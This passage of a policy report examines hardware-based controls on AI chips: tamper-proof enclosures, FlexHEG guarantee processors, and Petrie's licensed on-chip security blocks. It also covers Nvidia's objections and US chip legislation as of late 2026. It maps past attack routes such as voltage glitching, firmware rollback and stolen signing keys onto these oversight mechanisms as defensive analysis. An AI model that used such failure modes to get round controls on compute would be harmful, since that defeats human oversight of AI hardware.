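AI chips are much harder to enclose. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let that heat escape while keeping tools out. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing protections have not been tested extensively on chips like these. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem.

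Data centres also need to repair their machines. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, almost nine a day. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Technicians could not easily fix a chip inside an enclosure that nobody may open. False alarms would be expensive too. If each of 10,000 enclosures had a 1 per cent chance per year of destroying its chip by mistake, the owner would lose about two chips a week.

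Destroying a chip on command is not straightforward either. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, Mehmet (2025) described eight trials. Four clearly destroyed the chip, and in three others the chip survived or the result was unclear. Mehmet concluded that the method works when properly arranged, but eight trials with varying set-ups are very little evidence for a safeguard that would have to work nearly every time. The trials also did not test whether a sensor could detect an intruder soon enough.

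### A separate processor to check the work

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip, a combination called FlexHEG. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages would be in international agreements.

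*Technical Options* sets 25 design goals for FlexHEG. The system should keep accurate time, resist both software and physical attacks, and accept an update only if enough of the chosen parties approve it. Outsiders should be able to check that the system has no back doors. The paper roughly suggests that extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent would be acceptable in typical cases, and up to 20 per cent with high-level political support.

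In one version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the processor does not have to rely on the chip's own counters. This addresses the weakness that let hackers feed false hardware settings to the Switch's TSEC.

The goals also include readiness for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks very unlikely, since *Hardware-Level Governance* still rated FlexHEG as needing research and development in April 2026.

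### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker could take control of most of the processors in the record by defeating one check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes instead to spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block would perform an essential task, such as routing data, and would stop if it had no valid licence.

Each block generates a random number and sends it with a request for permission. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuits. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because the next request will contain a different number. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, which falls by one with each operation. The allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power.

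Petrie designed this as an off-switch, but it would also work somewhat like a prepaid electricity meter. The authority would know the most computing a chip could have done under its licences, though not how much the owner did or for what purpose.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance* doubts that 40,000 is enough once engineers add protection against glitches and eavesdropping. The criticism is fair, but even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5 per cent of the H100's transistors.

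Whether the blocks would fail independently matters more. If a glitch had a 1 per cent chance of defeating one block, the chance of defeating ten independent blocks at once would be 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. But blocks on the same chip may share a power supply, and identical blocks would share any design mistake. Petrie therefore suggests random timing and several different designs, including some that use no cryptography.

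The main design keeps no secret in the chip, so an attacker would have nothing like AMD's attestation keys to steal from it. Attackers would target the authority's private key instead. Petrie recommends several signatures on each licence and different keys for different batches of chips. Both would help, but the public keys are part of the circuit, so if a private key were stolen, nobody could replace the matching public key unless the chip also contained a spare.

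The table compares the proposals with past failures, assuming that engineers can build each one as designed:

| Past failure | Enclosure alone | FlexHEG, including its enclosure | Petrie's security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding mistake (Intel's BUP, Tegra X1) | No, if the attacker can still send data to the chip | Less likely, because outsiders can review a small design | Mostly, because the blocks run no firmware, but they could share a circuit mistake |
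| Return to old firmware (Intel version 11, early AMD Epyc) | No, if software can rewrite the flash memory | Yes, if the update rules include anti-rollback | Yes, for the licence check |
| Glitch through the circuit board (AMD, Tegra X2, Xbox One) | Probably, if the power circuits are inside | Probably, for the same reason | Probably, unless one glitch affects many blocks |
| Attestation key copied from a chip (AMD) | Only if the attacker has to open the enclosure | Harder, but the chip still holds a key | Yes, in the main design |
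| Memory traffic recorded (TEE.fail) | Yes, if the memory is inside | Yes, if the memory is inside | The traffic would reveal no licence key |
| Official software that omits the control (Nvidia's mining driver) | No | Less likely, because several parties approve updates | Yes, because software cannot remove a circuit |
| Stolen signing keys (Nvidia's certificates) | No | Only if the thief has too few keys to approve an update | Only if the thief has too few keys to approve a licence |

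### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that controls of this kind would make the company's chips less safe. It says a kill switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 and whose decryption keys officials could obtain. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and few people adopted it. Nvidia prefers optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

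Intel's engine lends this argument some support. Its remote-management feature was meant to help administrators, but an attacker could log in to it with an empty response. A meter would likewise add privileged code and a new connection to the outside. The danger would be greater with licences. Petrie acknowledges that anyone who destroyed all the authority's keys could permanently disable every chip that depended on them, and recommends backing up the keys in several places.

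CNAS replies that on-chip controls do not need secret monitoring or back doors. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on AI chips, makes a similar claim about government surveillance. The comparison with the Clipper chip is also weak in one respect, because the US government kept keys that could decrypt private conversations, while a meter's verifier would need only public keys. A thief who stole those could not use them to read the owner's data or forge a record.

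Designers could also build a meter that cannot switch anything off, which would answer much of Nvidia's objection. But the verifier would then have less power to make an owner install updates. Designers have to choose between a meter that is easier to cheat and one that is more dangerous if someone else gains control of it. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger, but would not protect against a flaw in the shutdown mechanism.

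Nvidia's alternative, optional software, suits a customer who wants to know what their chips are doing, but a determined owner could turn it off or alter it. Nvidia's chips already contain processors that run only firmware Nvidia has signed, so customers already run the risk that Nvidia will fail to protect its keys or will write flawed code. A meter would add to that risk.

### Law and products in late 2026

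No US law required a compute meter in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would first require a way to verify where advanced chips are. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the government would then have a year to study further measures, including tamper prevention and workload verification, and could require them within two years after that. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, since it was among three chip bills under consideration in November.

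The industry's position on location checks is unclear. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia had told him privately it could meet them. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) says that MIT Technology Review's reporting on chip tracking mentioned Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software. Data centres choose whether to install it, so it depends on the owner's cooperation.
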